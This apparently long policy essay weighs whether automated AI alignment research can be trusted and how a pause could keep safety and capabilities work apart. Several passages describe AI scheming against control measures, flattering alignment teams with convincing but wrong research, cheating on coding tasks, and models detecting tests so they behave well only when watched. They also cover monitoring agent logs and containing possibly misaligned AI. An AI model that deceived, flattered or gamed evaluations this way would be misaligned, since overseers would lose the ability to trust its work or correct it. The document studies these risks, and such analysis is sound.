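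A company could base its assessment on fewer studies, ideally on a single decisive experiment. But if an agent chooses which studies count, the company has to trust the agent's judgement of what is important, which is also hard to check.

### Convincing work from AI that is not scheming

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had made a related argument 16 months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He criticised work on *AI control*, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if an AI tries to defeat them. Control researchers mainly prepare for scheming by the first very useful AI systems. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range of estimates for the chance that such scheming succeeds, but he thinks most of the danger comes from the stronger AI that follows.

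In his median scenario, a company asks an AI of roughly human ability how to align superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. The company cannot safely test the proposal on a real superintelligence, so it mistakenly believes the problem is solved and lets the AI improve itself. In one variation, the AI flatters the alignment team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. In another, the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal and gets answers that satisfy it, because such answers are much easier to find than a solution. Someone might also correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, then wrongly conclude that its research can be trusted.

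That last mistake matters for the terms of a pause, because a company might promise to resume once it has shown that its automated researcher is not scheming, keep that promise, and still rely on bad research.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile and deserves a substantial share of safety work. He also wants people to study how to get useful research from AI that is not scheming, but as a separate problem. About eight months later, Wentworth answered that the two had identified their disagreement but had not really debated it. He expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's ranking of the dangers therefore remains a judgement, but even if Shlegeris is right about scheming, a company would still need protection against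 faulty research.

In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one reader asked whether testing the AI on questions with checkable answers, such as old puzzles in physics or biology, would reveal the problem. Someone predicted in reply that the same AI would make real breakthroughs in those fields but produce slop in alignment, because training on hard-to-check work rewards whatever appeals to the evaluators' biases. AI has since settled well-known open problems in mathematics, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Such results show that a model is capable, but not that its judgement about a safety case is sound.

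### How much of the work can people check?

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds work with a clear score to his distinction between experimental and conceptual research:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a clear score | They see whether the number improves | Making a model cheat or flatter less often |
| Ordinary experimental science | They interpret experiments and test further predictions | Studying a model's internal workings |
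| Conceptual work | They think and argue about it | Threat models, overall strategies, safety cases |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating experimental science and a poor one with conceptual work such as philosophy or political debate, where disagreements last for generations. An idea can move from one category to the other. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so he would not count it as conceptual in his sense. The distinction depends on whether an idea can be tested before somebody has to rely on it.

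He therefore wants to automate the checkable research first. Automated researchers could then run very large numbers of experiments on how to help people judge the rest, and could also study the AI that produced the work. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. To trust an AI in a similar way, people would need to know how it behaves on tasks whose answers they cannot check. Experiments on its training and internal workings could provide some of that knowledge.

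Carlsmith admits that nobody knows how far this will go. A huge team of untrained workers probably could not judge new research in string theory, even if they split the job into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. Human experts might be just as unable to judge superhuman research. He thinks the immediate problem is easier, because the first automated researchers only have to match the best human researchers.

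He also accepts that a safety case for such a researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this does not require major conceptual advances that nobody could test. He points out that if people did need a lot of AI help with the conceptual work, it would have to come from something other than the automated researcher they were trying to build, or the plan would be circular.

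Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the middle category, experimental alignment research. Carlsmith compares it to biology or physics, but a biologist can usually find out whether a drug works, while an alignment researcher may run a good experiment on a substitute and still not know what the result implies about a superhuman system. If most experimental work depends on judging what such results imply, less of it is checkable than Carlsmith hopes, and the automated researchers he wants to use on oversight may give misleading answers about oversight.

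### What could make the work trustworthy

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for hard-to-check tasks. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a company that wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. The company also cannot check whether the skill has carried over unless it can judge the harder task, which was the original difficulty.

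Irving told 80,000 Hours that he saw this kind of generalization fail in Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. After they added some training on poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that better models may generalize better, but he thinks companies rely too much on generalization.

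The other approach is scalable oversight, especially methods that divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent, but dividing the work helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is also difficult, because existing debate methods mostly treat a claim as a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment consists of many probabilities that depend on one another.

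An older experiment at OpenAI revealed another weakness. Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the solution. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could find. If the honest debater objected that the argument must be wrong somewhere, the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to the flaw. Barnes and her colleagues had fixed earlier loopholes but could not fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. The debaters were people, so the weakness lies in the method itself and could affect any AI debaters with limited ability.

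To test possible remedies, researchers need hard problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can judge and other people cannot, so that researchers can measure which methods help the non-experts most. They also suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended. Other proposals deal with shared errors more directly:

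- Test agents on forecasting events that are linked, to see whether they combine the probabilities correctly.
- Have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer hidden links to find.
- Tell one AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and see which ones a team with AI assistance fails to catch.

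Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with dependencies that somebody has thought of, but not with unknown ones.

Irving and Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, have since helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments and wants to automate both. Computers can check a formal proof, and theory and experiment give researchers two ways to screen out false progress. This resembles the additional check in the invented example, provided that the two methods miss different errors. The proofs will describe simplified versions of AI systems, so even a correct one will leave doubts that experiments have to address. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to spend heavily on automation, but its founders are "not confident that automation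 will work in time".

### Human errors and capabilities research

The best reply to the paper is that alignment without a measurable goal is difficult for human researchers too, as a commenter on Griffin's note pointed out. This is a problem for anyone who would pause AI and simply leave the research to people, because those researchers could also end the pause because of a convincing mistake.

Human researchers do have an advantage, according to Carlsmith, because their colleagues often have good evidence that they are trying to do sound work and not merely to win approval. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI. Human research is also slower, which leaves more time for others to find its mistakes.

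Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that AI's work is hard to check in capabilities research too. Models already cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities researchers give them, and they could flatter a research director into pursuing a bad plan. Such failures slow capabilities research, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix them. Companies also want AI to do biology and other sciences, and the methods they develop for this could also help with alignment. Leaving scheming aside, Carlsmith would by default expect alignment to be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work, but he believes there are particular reasons to think otherwise.

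He thinks this is only partly reassuring. A bad idea in alignment could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas one in capabilities research may waste an expensive training run. Companies might also automate capabilities research long before the other sciences, in which case the better checking methods would arrive too late.

Another reply is to give automated researchers only work that people can check, as Anthropic did in its August experiment. Benchmarks remove human judgement from the scoring, but people still have to decide what the scores mean because, as the paper on that experiment acknowledges, benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

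### What a company would lose by pausing

The main benefit claimed by those who argue against pausing is research that makes more capable AI safe. If people cannot check that research, a company that builds an automated researcher takes on the danger of a more capable system and gets safety evidence it cannot rely on. The research might even leave the company worse off, by making it more confident that the system is safe. A company that paused would therefore give up very little.

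It seems more likely that people can check some of the work. In that case, a company that pauses loses only the checkable research that a stronger system would have added, such as better training against known failures. Existing models already do much of this kind of research. The company would still need people to decide whether the evidence as a whole justified going further, so the prospect of an automated safety case is a poor reason to skip the pause.

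Automated research may be more useful for showing that a pause should continue than for showing that it can end. If an agent finds a situation in which a safety method fails, people can often confirm the failure by repeating the test. To conclude that no such situation exists, they have to combine a lot of indirect evidence, which may contain shared errors. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* hopes that AI below superintelligence will produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make people more cautious. Irving has similar hopes for Resolution, which would publicise any serious obstacles it found.

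Irving thinks the right time to slow down is now, or some time ago. He told 80,000 Hours that even a pause of a few months before an especially dangerous training run would let companies move resources from capabilities to safety. They could also adopt alignment methods that make development two to ten times slower, which no company can easily do in a race. A pause would also give reviewers time to read automated research properly, although they would still need new kinds of checks to find errors they all tend to miss.

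## Ways to automate safety research without automating capabilities research

A pause lets a company move resources from capabilities research to safety research only if someone can keep the two separate. The same AI can do both, so a company or a government has to control what the AI works on, what happens to its results, or which models anyone may train. Outsiders also need a way to tell when a company is cheating.

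### Freezing capability

The most direct proposal is to stop building more capable models and use the existing ones for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, includes pauses in which capabilities research stops and safety research continues.

The largest-scale version is Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes a deal in which the United States and China put almost all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. The two countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as able as the greatest human experts. This AI spends the following years on alignment research. Nobody has to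 trust it fully at first, because it runs in sealed data centres and is monitored by AI from other companies and countries. Its early work is meant to make it trustworthy enough for more important research.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI researchers and assigns 5,000 of them (5%) to safety. If it freezes capabilities research and moves the other 95,000 to safety, its safety labour grows 20-fold. In six months, all 100,000 would do as much safety work as the original 5,000 would have done in ten years.

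That figure should be lowered for several reasons, starting with limited computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that a leading company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If customers keep their share, safety research can have at most 55%, or 11 times as much as before. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, progress speeds up by a factor of √(20 × 11), or about 15.

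People also have to check the results. One commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, a post by the researcher Simon Lermen, guessed that automation would probably not speed up alignment more than threefold, because skilled people take so long to tell good research from research that only looks good. Suppose this limit applies to half of the work and programs can score the rest. Suppose also that a third of the problems appear only in models stronger than the frozen ones, so nobody can work on them yet.

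| Assumption added at each step | Speed compared with before | Progress in six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI researchers move to safety | 20 times | 10 years |
| Compute for safety grows only 11-fold | 15 times | 7.4 years |
| Half of the work needs human checking, which grows threefold | 9 times | 4.5 years |
| A third of the problems appear only in stronger models | 6 times | 3 years |

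The table still somewhat overstates progress, because it averages the two halves of the work and a safety case needs both. If everything else has to wait for the part that people must check, six months of work yields only a year's progress.

A company that did not freeze would get half a year's worth of work from its 5,000 researchers, or about 1.1 years' worth if their efficiency doubled every three months, as it did on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. So freezing yields much more work under the moderate discounts and about as much under the harshest. Even then, the company that froze has not built a more dangerous system in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if developers move twice as fast, they replace each generation of AI in half the time, which leaves it half as long to contribute to safety research.

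Inspectors could enforce a freeze by looking for forbidden training runs, which need a lot of chips. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A company that froze alone would be harder to check, because it could train a stronger model and never release it.

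A more serious problem is that a frozen model can still invent better training methods. A company could save them until the freeze ended, or a developer breaking the freeze could use them immediately. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who broke the freeze and had a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a frozen leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects such progress to slow during a pause if researchers have less compute for experiments, but automated research could speed it up again.

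A freeze also does not remove the danger of running the frozen models. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of running an existing one, which adds up month by month. A company that gives 100,000 agents more freedom to do safety research may therefore take on a new risk, even though it trains no new model.

### Reserving a share of compute

A government could let capabilities research continue but guarantee safety research a minimum share of resources. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use some percentage of their compute for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally in public view. Companies could use the rest for capabilities. Because automated researchers run on chips, such a rule would also divide AI labour among these uses.

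This rule can be mild or very strict, depending on the percentages it requires. The AI Futures Project notes that requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers would amount to a pause on frontier capabilities. That would also leave no compute for safety research, so a government that wanted a pause for the sake of alignment would have to raise the safety minimum instead.

Gan calculates how much a larger share of compute for safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 51% if the company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan built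 the scenario from other people's judgements of the risk, so these figures are useful for comparing policies but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

The extra compute could also come from capabilities research, which would slow development as well. In Gan's scenario, capabilities research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and ordinary internal use, so the research share could be below 64%, but the figure gives some support to taking the compute from capabilities research.

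A breach would appear in a company's compute records if those were good enough. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload. It used best-effort labels from one week to estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the training is for safety.

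Companies have not agreed to anything like this. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord under which they monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no compute share for safety research. Given OpenAI's experience with its 20% promise, a share that nobody audits would probably achieve little.

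Even perfect accounts would not show how much the safety research also advanced capabilities. Gan tests what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research does not advance capabilities, the regulator's ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. If it might, the increase can reach 5.9 points, mainly because a regulator who had known about the overlap would have ordered more safety research. The overlap therefore makes the right share harder to set as well as to enforce.

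### Would companies move their AI to safety?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies would choose to switch most of their human-level AI to alignment research. They already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities. He argues that if it made sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, it would make sense to put most human researchers on it now. The leading company would also have a rival a few months behind it, so it could always say it couldn't yet spare the AI.

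Companies could answer that their priorities will change when their systems become dangerous. OpenAI did give alignment projects priority for secure computers during its slowdown. Dickens accepts that an altruistic company might push ahead now and switch later, but would find the promise easier to believe if companies were already more cautious.

One reply to Dickens is that the share of resources devoted to alignment might not have to change. If a company keeps that share at 5%, its alignment researchers become more capable along with its AI, at the same time as the problem gets harder. Alignment research may also gain more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because some of it is theory that needs hardly any compute, while capabilities research needs a great deal. Leike made a related argument in 2022 when he attributed most AI progress to compute. People might also find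 an alignment method that keeps working as AI grows more capable, after which alignment research would not need to keep pace with capabilities research.

Dickens agrees that a constant share could be enough but expects it would not be. He also points out that the reply fits badly with Anthropic's reason for building frontier models, which is that safety researchers need to experiment on them. If researchers do need to, alignment research will also require more and more compute. Another participant in the discussion suspected that companies would fund alignment only to the extent that misalignment visibly interfered with their other work. That would pay for a lot of research on agents that ignore instructions, but much less on models that work well and hide their aims.

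*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the same share would produce the same balance. Capabilities researchers have benchmarks that a model cannot pass by pretending to be capable. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly lack such benchmarks, and they face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can ignore, such as what a model should do when the people it answers to disagree.

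A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. An automated researcher could therefore score higher on an alignment benchmark by making the model better at detecting tests.

Lermen claimed in June that alignment research mostly lacks metrics. Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, published two months later, weakens that claim, but only for failures that people already know how to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion about relative speed.

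The size of the difference matters a lot for the constant-share reply. If automation made capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research four times as fast, then with a constant 5% share, alignment would advance at 40% of its old pace relative to capabilities. To restore the balance, the company would have to raise the share to about 12%. A willing company could easily do that, so Lermen's argument is strongest where extra AI labour barely helps, as on the conceptual questions.

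### Approving projects and reading the logs

A company could also let AI work only on an approved list of safety projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends something close to this for a single project developing AGI. The project would draw up research agendas for using AI on safety, its board would limit the AI's authority, and oversight would become stricter as the AI sped up research more.

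Such a rule is easier to apply to AI than to people, because a company can record every command that an agent runs. A reviewer could compare the record with the approved project and flag an agent that had spent its time on something else, such as making training cheaper. But the records would be too long for people to read in full. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, in a day. A thousand people reading full time could read roughly 100 million words a day, or about 0.01% of the total. With the 100,000 agents in the earlier example, they could read about 0.001%.

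Reviewers would therefore have to check samples and rely on AI monitors, which again raises the question of whether people can trust AI to check AI. But the monitors would only have to detect that an agent was working on something else, which is a narrower task than judging whether the research is right.

Plan A would let people anywhere help with safety research by requiring total research transparency. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn which research is frightening and stop it. Outside researchers could also build on the safety work and find mistakes in it.

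If AI companies publish their research, others could build on the capabilities work as well as the safety work. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with three alternatives: publishing with redactions, keeping algorithms secret while still allowing new training runs, and banning AI research that uses a lot of compute. Full publication allows the best-informed public debate about safety cases but gives up secrecy about algorithms. Redactions protect some of the secrets, but a company could also use them to hide a forbidden project. The ban avoids both problems but would also rule out large alignment experiments.

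An agent can also stay on an approved project and discover something that makes models more capable. Nothing in its log would count as a breach, so somebody has to control what the company does with the discovery.

### Controlling what goes into new models

A regulator could require companies to get approval before using the results of research in training. This would combine two ideas that Carlsmith discusses. The first is to require approval, based on a safety case, before each potentially dangerous step in development. The second is *attested training*, in which a company uses cryptography to prove what code, data and amount of compute it used to train a model. The regulator could approve the methods in advance and then check that the company had used only those.

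Reviewers would detect a breach by a mismatch between the approved recipe and the proof, so they would not have to read every agent's log. The gate would not detect a model trained on computers outside the system, or an engineer who used a slightly altered idea from a forbidden result.

Many alignment results are useless until somebody trains a model with them, so the gate cannot simply keep new research out of training. A reviewer has to decide case by case whether a method improves safety enough to justify the capability it adds. This is manageable for a few methods a year but much harder for thousands.

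A participant in the discussion of Lermen's earlier post suggested a "Responsible Automation Policy", under which companies would take longer between training a model and using it internally. This would delay the use of each new model to speed up research on the next. Companies could still train the models, and their alignment researchers would also have to wait to use them.

### Building narrower tools

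Safety researchers might not need a general-purpose AI for much of their work. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to stop building systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. For alignment, such tools might check proofs for errors, interpret a model's internal activity or watch for suspicious behaviour.

In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Lermen expects AI to help with interpretability, though he is less hopeful about automated alignment as a whole. He adds that people could see that an AI is plotting without knowing how to build one that isn't. A reader suggested tools that make mistakes in research easier to spot. These could be especially valuable because human checking was the tightest limit in the allocation example, so doubling a reviewer's speed would help with everything else.

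Testers could check whether a tool is really narrow by giving it tasks outside its field. But many narrow tools are useful for both safety and capabilities research. A program that debugs safety experiments, for example, can debug capabilities experiments too. Engineers could also connect narrow tools, such as one that suggests ideas and one that tests them, until the combination did most of what a general researcher does. And companies would have to give up general models, which already exist and are more convenient. Carlsmith thinks tool AI could bring many benefits, but guesses that its advocates underestimate what people would lose.

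### When one method serves both purposes

Research that improves both safety and capability is a problem for all of these proposals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example. Alignment researchers developed it largely because people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do, but can recognise it when they see it. Companies then used it to turn models that only continued a piece of text into chatbots that follow instructions, which were far more useful and easier to sell. Pachocki counts it among the methods that tie alignment to general progress in AI.

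Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have passed most of these controls. A reviewer would have been right to list it as a safety project, and a company could honestly have charged its cost to the safety budget. A regulator reviewing it before training would have had to accept both its safety benefits and its capability gains, or neither. It would even have met the rule about narrow tools, since it relies on a model that only predicts which answers people prefer.

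A freeze would have done somewhat better, because researchers could have developed the method on existing models while the ban on larger ones limited its effect on capability. But the method also made existing models more useful without anyone training a larger one. The rules of a freeze therefore need to specify what is frozen, because a ban on any improvement in what a model can do would also ban some of the training that makes models safer.

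So no rule can separate the two kinds of research completely. A regulator could still rank projects by how much each is likely to help safety relative to capabilities. Studying how deliberately misaligned models behave, or how to catch a scheming model, probably does little to advance capabilities. A general method for learning from bad labels, like the one Anthropic's agents were looking for, could advance them a lot. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that security research poses a different problem, because AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

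The participant who proposed a Responsible Automation Policy thought people worried too much about this overlap, because companies are automating capabilities research as fast as they can, and a useful idea that leaks from alignment research makes little difference to them. This argument is sensible during a race, but in a successful slowdown such leaks might become one of the main sources of capabilities progress, so keeping alignment research separate from capabilities research would matter much more.

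### How a coordinated slowdown changes the choice

In other ways, a coordinated slowdown makes automated safety research easier. A company that stops alone can use up its lead over its rivals, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use. Either way, its rivals' progress limits how long it has for that research. If its rivals slow down too, it can switch most of its AI to safety research without falling behind.

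Carlsmith disputes that developers would still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by cheating whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so verification could be enough to keep both slow. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that this fails if one side does not believe in the danger.

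He considers alignment research, including automated alignment research, the key goal of such a slowdown. Allowing this research makes the agreement harder to design than one for a complete stop. A national regulator can read companies' safety cases and keep their secrets, but the United States would not readily show its best algorithms to inspectors who might pass them to China. If both countries stopped everything, they would have fewer secrets to share, but nobody would be doing the alignment research the time was meant for.

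*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of the leading companies, called for preparations of this kind. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who included Amodei, Pachocki and Leike, wrote that the world might need more time to deal with new risks, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

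They did not call for a pause or say whether automated safety research should continue during a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reader who explains that pausing means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On that reading, safety research could continue with as much AI as companies were willing to give it, and the controls would apply to whatever drove the acceleration.

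The think tank IFP describes a policy in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage companies that crossed a threshold to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer. AI might still advance much faster than it does today. The policy is similar to reserving a share of compute for safety research and has the same weakness, because companies would have some incentive to describe their capabilities research as safety research.

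The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, took a stricter position on 28 September. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), argued that governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until "the research to make it safe has been done". He was repeating a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Brakel also wanted more investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

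Brakel puts the limit before the safety research, so the limit's scope matters. If it only stops AI from developing its own successors, agents can keep testing and repairing existing models, and the research needed to end the limit can proceed. If it covers all AI research by AI, people would have to do the safety research nearly alone, as the circularity objection describes, and the limit might last for a very long time. Brakel's word "limit", rather than "ban", leaves room for the narrower version, but a law would have to define which research is covered.

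### Pausing now or waiting for better help

People who want a slowdown also disagree about when it should begin. Lermen's argument about relative speed supports pausing earlier. If AI speeds up capabilities long before it is much good at alignment, a company that waits for AI's help with alignment has to go through the most dangerous acceleration first. Carlsmith adds that more capable AI may make biological attacks easier, in which case a later pause would take place in a more dangerous world. Safety research is also worth more when done early in Gan's model, because the knowledge reduces every later risk.

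The case for waiting is that a pause may not last long, so people should use it when each month produces the most safety research. Stronger models would do more of that research and let researchers study problems that weaker models don't have. Clearer evidence of danger might also persuade governments to pause for longer. Alexander expects any deal between the United States and China to weaken eventually. He notes that the main US–Russian nuclear treaties held for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore allows AI to reach the level of top human experts before development pauses.

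Waiting is safe only if AI becomes this helpful before it becomes dangerous. Some who favour waiting argue that models have so far improved faster at programming and mathematics than they have become misaligned, though one of them admits that nobody has good tests for alignment. Plan A relies on its sealed data centres to contain AI that might be misaligned. Even if this containment works, the AI may lack the judgement for the hardest part of the work. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

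The disagreement has narrowed since 2023 because models have become far more useful for alignment research. Later models would still be more helpful, but a company could get the first large gain in labour immediately by assigning existing models to safety research.

Carlsmith prefers a process in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and keep asking whether more delay is worthwhile, rather than relying on a single pause. He roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how heavily one counts the people who would die in the meantime. He thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily achieve that, because researchers would start with the easiest problems.
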